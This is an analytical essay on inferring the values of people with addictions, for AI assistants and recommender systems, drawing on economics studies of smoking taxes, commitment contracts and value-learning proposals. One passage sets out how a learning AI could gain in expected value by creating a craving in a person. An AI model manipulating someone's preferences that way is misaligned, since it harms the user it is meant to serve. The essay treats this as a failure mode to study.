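System 1 works much like the cue in Theory B, since it makes people act with a fixed probability whatever they prefer. The model can separate impulse from reflection because system 2 alone decides whether to visit. Users make this decision before any content can tempt them, so it serves as an advance choice. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a normative assumption.

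For someone with an addiction, the decision to visit may be impulsive too. A notification is a cue, and someone who picks up his phone when it buzzes may not have considered whether he wants to spend the next half-hour on it. If system 1 can also start a visit, frequent visits no longer show that system 2 approves of them. This model would treat a gambler who returns to the casino every night as having decided each time, after deliberation, that the visit was worth it.

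Other models infer utility from the timing of visits. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user interacts more often if the utility he gets from the content exceeds a threshold, and less often if it falls short. That rule alone would make the use of good content grow without limit, so the model adds a level of interest that falls with long use. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues also use a statistical model of when events occur, with the aim of separating utility from engagement. Timing can reveal utility only if impulses and considered judgements affect it differently, for example if an impulse affects behaviour for an hour and a worthwhile experience brings people back for months. That may well be true of clickbait, but it is much less likely to be true of drugs, since sensitization can last for years and people relapse long after their last dose. An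 algorithm that treated returning over a long period as a sign of utility would therefore assign a high utility to heroin.

A system that learns from behaviour can also have a reason to create the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that could change a person's apparent preferences and assigns only a small probability to the new ones being his real values. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of value for him if it leaves him alone. If it gives him a craving that is easy to satisfy, it will achieve 9.95 by his original values, but 20 if the craving counts as a real value. If the probability of this is 1%, creating the craving has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.05. This is more than 10, so the AI would create the craving, even though by its own estimate this will probably leave him slightly worse off.

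### Would unlimited choices be enough?

Steinhardt and Evans claimed that standard algorithms would not find Bob's true values even with unlimited data on what he would do in random imagined situations. The example of the 80% smoker supports this for ordinary situations. Changing tastes and forced smoking predict the same behaviour on days with and without cues, so data on more imagined days would not help an algorithm distinguish them.

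The claim still holds when the imagined situations include offers made in advance. A man who knows that cues force him to smoke will pay to remove them, and a man whose tastes change will not, but a standard algorithm can explain the payment while still assuming a near-rational planner. It needs only to infer that the cue is unpleasant. If abstaining on a cue day is worth −2.59 and smoking is worth −1.21, a near-rational man smokes on 80% of cue days and pays up to 1.21 to remove the cue, exactly like the man whom the cue forces. The algorithm would therefore infer that smoking is the best thing for the forced man whenever a cue is present.

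The offer to remove the cigarettes and leave the cue would expose this mistake, since the forced man would pay for it and the rational man would refuse. But the algorithm could then infer that the forced man dislikes having cigarettes within reach, and it could explain his response to each new offer by assigning a value to another feature of the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that such an explanation always exists. Steinhardt and Evans are therefore right about any algorithm that assumes a near-rational planner and lets the reward function depend on anything.

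Their claim is weaker against an algorithm that includes forced smoking among its possible planners and assigns value only to smoking itself, not to the presence of a cue or a packet. With a few well-chosen offers, this algorithm would identify a man who knows that cues overpower him. But some people really do find it unpleasant to sit near a packet of cigarettes, and the restriction on value would make the algorithm misread them.

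Bob is a harder case than that man because he would turn down a cure. His refusal fits both a smoker who values smoking and one who does not realise how little control he has. An experimenter could show him a record of how often he had smoked after expecting not to, and then repeat the offer. Accepting it would be good evidence that he had been unaware of his weakness. If he still refused, he might value smoking, or he might not believe the record.

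Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the decision-maker as well. They imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may think her cards are good and want to win the money, or she may think her opponent's are better and want to flatter him by losing. We can't tell which from that one bet, but we might be able to from the program she runs, if one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from her opponent's confidence. This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A brain has no named variables, and researchers have so far worked out what its signals mean largely by asking people how they feel.

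## Prices, taxes and commitments: how people with addictions choose

Some existing measures are roughly equivalent to selling smokers the removal of tomorrow's cue, which nobody does. Governments raise tobacco taxes and ban smoking in bars, and researchers have offered smokers and drinkers contracts under which they lose money if they relapse. The economic models differ on who should welcome these measures, so people's responses might show which model is right.

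### Cutting down before a price rise

According to the theory of rational addiction, smokers cut down when they expect cigarettes to become more expensive. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested whether people smoke more when past and future prices are lower, and their results tended to support the theory. They also found that the long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response. Addiction would produce this pattern, because smoking less this year weakens the urge to smoke next year. If half of each year's reduction carries over to the next, the full effect of a lasting price rise is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first-year effect.

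People who never think ahead can have habits too, so the response to future prices is the more important result. Economists have usually looked for it with an equation like this one:

cₜ = a₀ + a₁cₜ₋₁ + a₂pₜ + a₃cₜ₊₁

Here cₜ is consumption in year t and pₜ is the price. If a₁ is positive, past consumption raises present consumption, as in any habit. If a₃ is positive, present consumption rises with next year's consumption, which economists take as a sign that people plan ahead. In the theory, a₃ divided by a₁ gives the weight people put on next year compared with this one.

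*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the standard method to Canadian national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges were also "rationally addictive". Milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

The main reason is that national consumption changes slowly. Suppose that people drink milk without any planning, and that each year's departure from the average is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random change. A statistician who predicts one year's consumption from the years on either side will give each of them a weight of

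0.9 / (1 + 0.9²) = 0.497

Both weights are positive, so the milk drinkers seem to have a habit and to plan ahead. Because the weights are equal, the drinkers also seem to care about next year exactly as much as this year. But next year's consumption is informative only because it depends on this year's.

Economists try to avoid this problem by replacing actual consumption in the neighbouring years with the amount that past and future prices would predict. This works only if prices do not respond to demand. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst got false signs of addiction when demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices, and also whenever consumption was highly persistent. National totals tend to be more persistent than individual records, so they are more prone to these false signs.

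Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, argue that the fault lies in the equation rather than the theory. Every optimal plan satisfies the equation, but so do infinitely many other paths, and on all of those consumption eventually explodes. They derived a different equation for the one stable path. It includes next year's price instead of next year's consumption, so people count as planning ahead only if that price affects what they consume now. When they tested it on simulated consumers who had habits but no foresight, it did not wrongly classify them as planners.

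Dragone and Raggi then returned to the Canadian data. They estimated the effect of next year's price on cigarette consumption at −0.140, with a standard error of 0.015, so people smoked less in the years before a price rise. The effect was not statistically significant for milk, eggs or oranges, and they conclude that only cigarettes are rationally addictive.

The result for cigarettes is clear, but the estimate for milk was 0.285 with a standard error of 0.169, which is compatible with anything from about −0.05 to 0.62. Even a positive effect would be consistent with planning, since people who expect a price rise may stock up beforehand. The data therefore show only that any response to future prices among milk drinkers is hard to measure, not that they ignore those prices. Both methods also use the price that people actually faced the following year, which assumes that they saw it coming.

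Even a perfect test of foresight would not show what smokers value. Anna and Ben, the smokers in the earlier example, both stopped before a tax took effect, although the tax harmed her and helped him. Gruber and Koszegi found that real smokers also respond to next period's price, which fits both rational addiction and present bias. Dragone and Raggi agree that the two models lead to equations of the same form, so consumption data cannot sharply distinguish them.

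### Are smokers happier when cigarettes cost more?

If two models predict the same smoking but different effects on welfare, researchers can measure welfare directly. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) did this in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, using surveys that had asked Americans since 1973 and Canadians since 1985 how happy they were. States and provinces had changed their cigarette taxes at different times, so the researchers could compare people's answers before and after a tax change.

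They could not simply follow the happiness of smokers, because a tax changes who smokes. If the most cheerful smokers quit, the remaining smokers will be less happy on average even if nobody's mood has changed. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore used age, income, education, religious attendance and other characteristics to estimate each person's probability of smoking. They then tested whether a tax rise changed the happiness of likely smokers compared with that of unlikely ones:

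unhappiness = … + δ × tax + θ × P(smoker) + γ × tax × P(smoker)

The dots stand for differences between places, years and kinds of people. If γ is negative, a higher tax reduces unhappiness more among likely smokers than among others.

Each extra cent of cigarette tax lowered the proportion of unhappy people more among smokers than among non-smokers, by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada, where taxes were much higher.

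The rational addiction model does not predict this, because a rational smoker who would be better off smoking less could do so without a tax. Present bias does, at least for smokers who are aware of their bias.

The effects are so large they are hard to believe. By these estimates, a 50-cent tax would reduce unhappiness among American smokers by as much as moving them from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that cutting smoking by 60% would remove all unhappiness among these smokers. They call the effects surprisingly large, but say smoking is a very negative influence on many smokers' lives.

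The way the method estimates smoking may be part of the explanation. Among Americans whose habits were known, the average predicted probability of smoking was 46% for smokers and 30% for non-smokers. The data therefore mostly compare groups about 16 points apart, and the model multiplies the difference between such groups by about six to estimate the effect of being a smoker. Likely smokers are also less educated and more often unemployed, so if something else improved such people's lives when taxes rose, the method would multiply that too. Gruber and Mullainathan checked for other causes of this kind, such as the business cycle, long-term trends and public spending, and the result mostly held. In the 2005 version, they stress that other excise taxes did not have the same effect.

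A more basic problem is that a survey records happiness at one time, while rational addiction concerns a whole life. In the two-year example, news of a tax led Bob to abstain in the year he lost his job. His total utility fell from 13 to 12, so the tax harmed him. But his utility in the second year was 10 instead of 7, so he would have reported being happier in a survey that year because of the tax.

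Gruber and Mullainathan recognised this and looked for an immediate effect in the larger Canadian surveys. Between one survey and the next, a one-dollar tax rise reduced unhappiness by 4.4 percentage points in the quarter of people most likely to smoke and by 0.9 points in the quarter least likely to. The gap is about twice its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. But the surveys were at least a year apart, and Gruber and Mullainathan admit that a rational smoker who had quit could start to feel the benefits in that time.

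### Taxes compared with smoking bans

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) analysed survey answers from 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. Higher cigarette prices went with lower life satisfaction among likely smokers, including those who wanted to quit. Smoking bans had little effect on average, but raised the life satisfaction of smokers who wanted to quit.

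*Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (Leicester and Levell, 2016) used almost 20 years of British data on the same individuals and measured psychological well-being on a 36-point scale. According to Frontier Economics' summary, *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can improve smokers’ well-being*, higher taxes modestly improved the well-being of likely smokers compared with other people, while bans had no such effect. Odermatt and Stutzer also describe a US study by Brodeur (2013) that found a third pattern of results.

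| Where | Higher taxes or prices | Smoking bans |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada (Gruber and Mullainathan) | Likely smokers less often unhappy, compared with others | Not studied |
| United States (Brodeur) | No difference between smokers and non-smokers | A gain for smokers who did not quit, compared with others |
| Britain (Leicester and Levell) | A modest gain for likely smokers, compared with others | No clear effect |
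| Europe (Odermatt and Stutzer) | Likely smokers less satisfied | Smokers who want to quit more satisfied |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. Odermatt and Stutzer point out that smokers may gain relative to non-smokers only because non-smokers became less happy. When they took this into account in an earlier version of the British study, it was no longer clear whether smokers had gained. The objection is weaker against the American result, where a one-dollar tax raised unhappiness among non-smokers by an estimated 3.2 points but smokers gained 15.6 points relative to them, a net gain of 12.4.

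The European results fit the models of temptation and cue-triggered mistakes better than they fit present bias. Those models favour bans over higher prices because bans remove some of the situations that tempt a smoker, whereas present bias predicts that both measures should help. The British data do not show the benefit from bans, but Britain had only four regions with different starting dates, compared with 30 starting dates in the European data.

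None of these studies measures valuing directly. Someone can be happier without a thing he values, or less happy because he is doing something difficult that he thinks is worthwhile. The European result is still useful to an assistant, because the smokers who benefited from bans had said they wanted to stop. It gives no reason to expect a benefit for Bob, who has never said so.

### Contracts that penalise a relapse

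Unlike a tax, which applies to every smoker, a commitment device works only for people who choose it. Smokers often make informal commitments. Gruber and Mullainathan cite evidence that people trying to quit bet with others, announce their decision and arrange things so that smoking will embarrass them. A consistent planner would have no use for these devices, just as they would have none for the locked clinics.

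In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a commitment contract. Smokers who accepted deposited their own money and lost it if they later failed a nicotine test. Few accepted, but smokers who were offered the contract were more likely to pass the test than those who were not. In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Schilbach paid cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai to be sober, and let some of them choose between these payments and money without conditions. The payments made drivers more sober during the day. Some drivers chose the sobriety payments even when the unconditional sum was larger than the most they could earn by staying sober.

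The size of the unconditional sum matters for interpreting that choice. If both options pay the same, a driver who expects to be sober anyway loses nothing by choosing the conditional one, and may choose it to please the researcher. If the unconditional option pays more and he still chooses the conditional one, he presumably wants the pressure to stay sober.

Many smokers refuse deposit contracts, and some may do so because they doubt that the contract will work, not because they are content to smoke. Suppose that quitting is worth 100 units to a smoker and the deposit is worth 50. He thinks the contract would raise his chance of quitting from 5% to 35%, an expected gain of 30 units. But he also sees a 65% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of 32.5 units. He therefore refuses, although he values quitting twice as much as the money.

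Another smoker may refuse because he is too confident, like the man who did not know that cues forced him to smoke. According to figures that Gruber and Mullainathan quote, 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

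Other smokers may have no money to spare, distrust whoever holds the deposit, or keep putting off the decision to sign, so a refusal is weak evidence that a smoker does not want to stop. Suppose that half of all smokers want to stop, that one in five of these accepts a contract, and that nobody else does. Among those who refuse, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 44% want to stop, so a refusal should lower an observer's estimate only from 50% to 44%. An acceptance would raise it to 100% in this example, and would still be strong evidence if a few smokers accepted for other reasons.

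### Limits on screen time and gambling

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song applied the same idea to smartphones. Participants could set limits on their future screen time, which *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) calls self-prescribed quantity limits. Allcott and colleagues combined such choices with a model of habit and temptation to estimate how much social media use is due to self-control problems.

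In a simplified example, Carla spends 100 minutes a day on social media. When she can set a limit for next week, she sets one that reduces her use to 80 minutes. An economist making this kind of estimate might conclude that self-control problems cause 20% of her use. As with Ben, this assumes that the plan made in advance is the correct one. It also assumes that she set the limit for her own sake, not because she thought the researchers would approve.

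The figure could also be too low. If Carla can override the limit, she may use her phone for 80 minutes when she would have preferred 60. If she does not realise how tempted she will be, she may not set a strict limit. The estimate would be too high if, when she set the limit, she forgot that her sister was about to have a baby and that she would want to see the photographs. Some of the 20 minutes she gave up would then have been worth having.

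Evidence from gambling gives some support to this last worry. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* summarises a 2008 study of an online gambling site where users could limit their own bets. Most users kept to their limits, and those who exceeded them bet rationally and did not suffer poor outcomes. An observer who treated every broken limit as a loss of control would have misjudged those gamblers. But people who set limits are probably more careful than other gamblers, so the result may not hold for people with the most serious gambling problems.

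### Before the dose and after it

An observer may also see a person make different choices at different times. In *Altered States* (2007), Badger and colleagues studied patients receiving buprenorphine, an opioid prescribed to treat heroin addiction. They asked patients how much an extra dose was worth to them, either shortly before or shortly after their regular dose. Patients valued the extra dose far more before their regular dose, when they were craving, than after it.

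If patients were going to receive the extra dose at once, both valuations could be right, just as food is worth more to a hungry person. But the valuations also differed when the extra dose would come days later. By then, a patient's condition would not depend on whether the researchers had asked him before or after his earlier dose, so his two valuations of the same future dose could not both be accurate.

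The experiment does not show which valuation was wrong. A craving patient may overestimate how much he will need the dose, while a satisfied one may forget how bad it feels to need it. An observer who looks only before dosing would conclude that the patient values opioids highly, and one who looks only afterwards that he doesn't much care about them. It would be better to ask the patient in both states about the same future dose, and then ask him again on the day it arrives. If he valued the dose much more while craving than he did on the day, this would suggest that craving distorts his forecasts.

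Relying on what people choose when they are calm may not avoid the problem. In the model in *Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences* (Chesterley, 2015), consuming something puts a person into a hot state in which they want more of it. When calm, the person foresees this and abstains more than they otherwise would.

Suppose one piece of chocolate is worth 2 units to a dieter, but eating it leads to a binge half the time, and a binge is worth −6. Eating one piece is worth 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so he refuses it. He would enjoy one piece and be glad to have it if he could be sure of stopping, but an observer who knew only about his calm refusals would infer that he places no value on chocolate. Some people who refuse a single drink may be in the same position.

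Chesterley tested the idea by having people eat a piece of chocolate before an experiment in which they could eat more. Among participants who were on a diet, he found some evidence that the first piece led them to eat more later. This held even when he had imposed the first piece, so the effect was not just due to people in the mood for chocolate choosing to start early. He thinks the first piece may have temporarily changed what they wanted. But he also suggests that indulging has drawbacks that are the same however much someone eats, such as sticky hands or a damaged self-image. Somebody who has already incurred them has less reason to refuse a second piece, even if his preferences haven't changed.

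### Is addictive drug use a choice?

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that people with addictions choose to take drugs, and that this choice responds to incentives as other choices do. Some treatment programmes give patients vouchers or money when drug tests show they have abstained, and this helps many of them to stop. Many people recover without treatment. Heyman thinks researchers underestimate how common this is because they often study patients in clinics, who have not recovered on their own.

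Cigarette prices also affect how much people smoke, which they would not do if smoking were a reflex that nothing could prevent. Odermatt and Stutzer report that a 10% rise in price typically reduces consumption by 3–5%, although more recent estimates are smaller.

However, these averages may reveal little about the people with the strongest addictions. Stoller and Huber (2026), in *Effect of Cigarette Price and Tax Increases on Smoking in Europe*, compared people in 27 EU countries who faced large tax rises between 2012 and 2020 with people whose taxes were stable. Tax rises reduced the proportion of people who smoked, mainly among those aged 15 to 24. Many smokers that age have not smoked for long, and some of the reduction may have come from people who never started. The estimates also changed depending on whether Stoller and Huber considered the size of a tax rise or only whether one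 happened.

Evidence from people who recover without treatment has a similar limitation. They may have had milder addictions than people treated in clinics, so neither group is representative of everyone with an addiction. Still, recovery figures show that addiction is often temporary, so an assistant should not assume that someone who smokes heavily now will do so for life.

In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013), Holton and Berridge reply to the argument from incentives. They hold that a strong enough incentive can overcome a strong pull, so the success of vouchers does not show that the pull was weak or that people welcomed it. Heishman and colleagues' experiment fits this view, since a larger payment led the men to choose money over a small dose of morphine but not over the largest dose.

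A voucher also has the same effect on people who smoke for different reasons. Suppose Carl feels a pull worth 5 units towards each cigarette but, when calm, values smoking it at −3, so his net inclination to smoke is 2 units. Dan feels no special pull but values each cigarette at 2 units. A voucher worth 1 unit stops neither man, while one worth 3 units stops both. If the vouchers end, both men start smoking again.

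Heyman is therefore right that incentives can change addictive behaviour, but this does not show that people value the drug without them. A better way to tell Carl from Dan would be to ask them, before the vouchers end, whether they would like to replace them with a deposit of their own money. Dan would have no reason to agree, but Carl might if he could afford the deposit and believed it would be enough to stop him.

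## Which signal an AI should learn from

Carl's and Dan's answers about a deposit would help an observer who had already decided that what a smoker says when calm counts for more than the fact that he smokes. Anyone designing an assistant for Bob has to make the same kind of decision. Researchers have proposed that such an assistant should learn from choices made with sound judgement, from pleasure, from stated approval or from choices made after reflection, and some would combine several of these.

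### Choices made with sound judgement

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge welfare from choices alone. They count one option as unambiguously chosen over another if a person never picks the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles (A above B, B above C, C above A), so economists can use it to compare outcomes. Bernheim and Rangel call it the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice.

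Because Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never overrules a choice, it often can't rank the options. For example, a man might smoke when he meets a cue and abstain otherwise. An analyst who ignored the cue would conclude that he was indifferent between smoking and abstaining, as Pennesi points out for choices of this kind. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, his choices conflict, so neither option ranks above the other. This would be true even if he abstained 999 times and smoked once, unless the analyst dismissed the one cigarette as a slip.

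Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, of which the most important for addiction is discarding choices made under conditions shown to impair judgement. If a designer discards the days with cues, abstaining ranks above smoking. But the days without cues might be the misleading ones, since people who feel no craving can forget how bad craving is. If the designer discards those days instead, smoking ranks above abstaining.

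An AI cannot tell from the choices alone which days to discard, so somebody has to decide. A designer could apply one rule to everyone, or a clinician could assess each person. People could also say in advance which of their choices an assistant should ignore, such as anything they order after midnight. This last option is the least paternalistic, but it only helps people who already distrust some of their own choices.

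Whoever decides whether a person's judgement was impaired needs evidence other than the choice itself. Otherwise "he smoked, so his judgement must have failed" would count as proof. Good evidence would be that a man had misunderstood his options, or that his forecasts while craving regularly turned out to be wrong. A high score on a craving marker is weaker evidence, because he may really get more from a cigarette when he craves one.

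None of this helps much with Bob, because discarding choices only removes evidence. If he smokes on calm days as well as stressful ones and turns down a cure, the remaining choices will favour smoking however many the designer discards, until none are left.

### Pleasure

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues against inferring values from choices. In one of his examples, children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five and so receive two. An AI that inferred their preferences directly from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

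Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward, and that the brain stores this association partly as good or bad feeling. He knows that wanting and liking can occur separately, and he focuses on liking because things people want but don't like seem closer to unwelcome compulsions. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

An assistant that learned from liking would not buy Bob cigarettes he doesn't enjoy. But if he enjoyed them and wanted to stop, it would keep buying them, the same mistake it would make with the Chicago drinkers. It would also never suggest an evening in the soup kitchen to someone who finds the work worthwhile but dull.

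Sotala's version can partly avoid these results, because he attaches the feeling to the concept of an activity as well as to the moment of consumption. Bob might enjoy a cigarette and still feel bad at the thought of being a smoker, and the volunteer might feel good about the soup kitchen while disliking the washing-up. But then the AI has to choose between two feelings. The feeling about the concept is also close to approval, and a camera pointed at Bob's face while he smokes would not record it.

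In a later solo paper, the economist Bernheim grants that defining welfare as well-being is intuitively appealing, but argues that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. He prefers to define welfare by choice. Even with a perfect minute-by-minute record of Bob's pleasure, we still wouldn't know how to weigh the relief of his ten o'clock cigarette against the next morning's cough.

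### Stated approval

Asking people is the obvious way to learn about goals that their behaviour does not serve. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes this case for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. It argues that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, meaning what people want to want. On one account, valuing consists of these preferences. A recommender that respected them would almost certainly have to ask its users about them.

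People's answers depend on how and when someone asks. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reviews evidence that ratings shift with the wording of the question, the person's mood, the examples offered for comparison, and the time since the person last used the item being rated. Bob might disapprove of smoking when a health app asks him and defend it when a colleague does, because each seems to expect a different answer.

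*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that replacing behaviour with stated preferences does not solve the problem, because people often cannot explain their preferences. They know what they decided intuitively but not how they decided it. This is a good reason not to rely on Bob's theory of why he smokes, but a weaker reason not to ask him whether the assistant should keep cigarettes in the house, which he can answer without explaining anything.

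People may also approve of a plan but misjudge how strong the temptation will be, like the high-school smokers who expected to have stopped within five years. If Bob says he will go to the bar and not smoke, his statement is evidence of his aim, but his record is better evidence of what will happen. An assistant could infer his aim from the statement, forecast his behavior from the record, and suggest a different bar, provided that its designer had not told it to infer both from the statement.

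### Choices made after reflection

A fourth proposal is to learn people's considered preferences, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines as the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. An assistant could help meet each of these conditions before asking Bob to choose.

Information matters if Bob is in denial about the harm. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people value many things for what they expect them to lead to. He writes the value of an outcome o as

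V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is its value for its own sake. An impact is the difference that the person believes o makes to the chance of another outcome, weighted by how much that outcome matters to him.

Suppose Bob gives a lifetime of smoking a value of 5 for its own sake and serious illness a value of −100. If he thinks smoking raises his risk of illness from 20% to 22%, its total value to him is 5 − 2 = 3. If it really raises the risk to 50%, the total would be 5 − 30 = −25, although his basic values are the same. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value it only because of a false belief. If an assistant can talk to Bob, telling him the figures and seeing whether he changes his mind is better than guessing.

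For the second condition, the assistant could offer Bob choices he may not have considered, such as nicotine without smoke, or a way to keep his breaks with colleagues without the cigarettes. He might have refused a cure because he didn't want to lose those breaks.

Self-control is the hardest condition to specify. Someone has sufficient self-control if he can act on his better judgement, so a designer would need to know Bob's better judgement before she could test his self-control. She can at least have the assistant ask him in different circumstances, such as on a quiet morning, again a week later, and once while he is craving a cigarette. If his answers differed, the assistant could show him all of them and ask which he stands by.

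This procedure depends on Bob's patience and on the assistant not leading him to an answer. A simple check for leading would be to present the same facts in two different orders on different days. If Bob's conclusion changed with the order, it would reflect the presentation more than his values.

### Separate reward functions for liking, wanting and approving

A project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety research, proposed that an AI should use several of these signals at once. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018) describes how to infer three reward functions for the same person. First the designer lists the states that matter, such as the possible states of a living room. The AI classifies the person's facial expressions in each state to estimate liking, applies inverse reinforcement learning to their actions to estimate wanting,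 and asks them to rate each state to estimate approving. It then puts the three on a common scale and combines them.

The estimate of wanting is the least convincing. People's actions also reflect their goals and habits, so a man who resists cigarettes because he disapproves of smoking would get a low score for wanting them, even if he craved them strongly. Inverse reinforcement learning also has to assume how people plan, because this can't be inferred from their choices alone.

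Nandi suggests several rules for combining the scores. The numbers below are invented scores for three ways Bob could spend his break. On each scale, 100 is the highest score of any state on the list.

| | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes outside with colleagues | 20 | 100 | −20 |
| Joins them but does not smoke | −10 | −30 | 40 |
| Spends the break somewhere smoke-free | 10 | 0 | 30 |

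One rule uses wanting alone, which Nandi regards as a description of how people act, and another uses approving alone, as a standard for how they should act. A third penalises each score by the square of its distance from 100:

R = −(100 − liking)² − (100 − wanting)² − (100 − approving)²

The fourth rule uses the lowest of the three scores if that score is below −5. Otherwise, it uses the approving score if that is below 0, and the average of all three if the approving score is 0 or higher.

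| Rule | Smokes | Joins them without smoking | Smoke-free break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting alone | **100** | −30 | 0 |
| Approving alone | −20 | **40** | 30 |
| Squared distances | **−20,800** | −32,600 | −23,000 |
| Thresholds | −20 | −30 | **13.3** |

The best option under each rule is in bold. If only approving counts, the best option is for Bob to stand among smokers and resist, which he may well fail to do. The squared distances are meant to favour options whose three scores are similar, but here they favour the cigarette, whose scores are furthest apart, because its wanting score is perfect.

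That result also depends on the scale. If the list of states had included something Bob wanted twice as much as a cigarette, his wanting score for smoking would have been 50. The squared distances for smoking would then have come to −23,300, and the smoke-free break would have won, even though nothing about Bob or his cigarettes had changed.

The threshold rule gives the most sensible answer for Bob. Contrary to Nandi's claim, though, it does not respect unanimity, because an option can score higher for liking, wanting and approving and still lose. An option that scores −4, −4 and −1 gets −1 overall, because its approving score is below 0. An option that scores −3, −3 and 1 is better in every respect but gets the average, −1.67. A designer could fix this with a smoother rule, but would still have to choose how much weight to give approval. Nandi suggests asking people how they want the AI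 to combine their own scores. Approval would then decide indirectly, because people would choose the rule they approve of.

### Asking when the signals disagree

Nandi also suggests that an AI could treat disagreement between the signals as a warning and ask the person. An AI with only one measure of what Bob values can't tell when that measure is wrong, but with three it can at least notice that he keeps seeking something he rates badly.

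Whether the assistant should ask Bob depends on how reliable his answer is likely to be. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that he would want it to buy cigarettes. The right choice gains 10 units and the wrong one loses 10, so buying them without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking uses up 1 unit of Bob's patience. If his answer is right 80% of the time, asking and doing as he says has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5. If his answer is right only 65% of the time, as may happen when he is craving a cigarette, the expected value falls to 2, the same as buying them without asking.

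The warning can also raise false alarms and miss real problems. The disc golfer who approves of playing but is angry throughout the game would set it off every day, and would soon tire of explaining himself. If Bob is in denial, he may want his cigarettes, enjoy them a little and approve of smoking them, so all three signals agree and the assistant never asks. Asking is a good response when a person's signals conflict, but the AI may still have misunderstood him when they agree.

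### Stated preferences on Twitter

Recommender systems offer the best tests so far of learning from something other than behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, chosen mainly by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

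Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated higher than one from the chronological list about 45% of the time. The algorithm's tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so engagement and stated preference conflicted over politics but mostly agreed elsewhere.

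Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative. They took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People apparently approve of some of the content that divides them, so an AI that showed them what they approve of would show them that content too. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing users' exposure to their own side, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users.

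Nobody used the alternative timeline, so the simulation cannot show whether people would have been more satisfied with it, or would have stayed. The algorithm had also picked about half of the tweets in the pool, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from opponents for the users who would have welcomed them.

### Ideal preferences for news articles

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built and tested a news recommender in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 articles, and trained models to predict both answers from how people responded to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 articles and then got a recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by their predicted actual preference, by their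 predicted ideal preference or at random.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal predictions were different articles. Typically, one article was about a paternity scandal and the other gave advice on personal finance. Everyone eventually read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
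| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants also said they would pay 19% more for the service that followed their ideals. These are substantial benefits for a single article, but some people may have said that advice on personal finance helped them because they thought it should. Measures that depend less on participants' self-image, such as whether they came back a month later, would be more persuasive.

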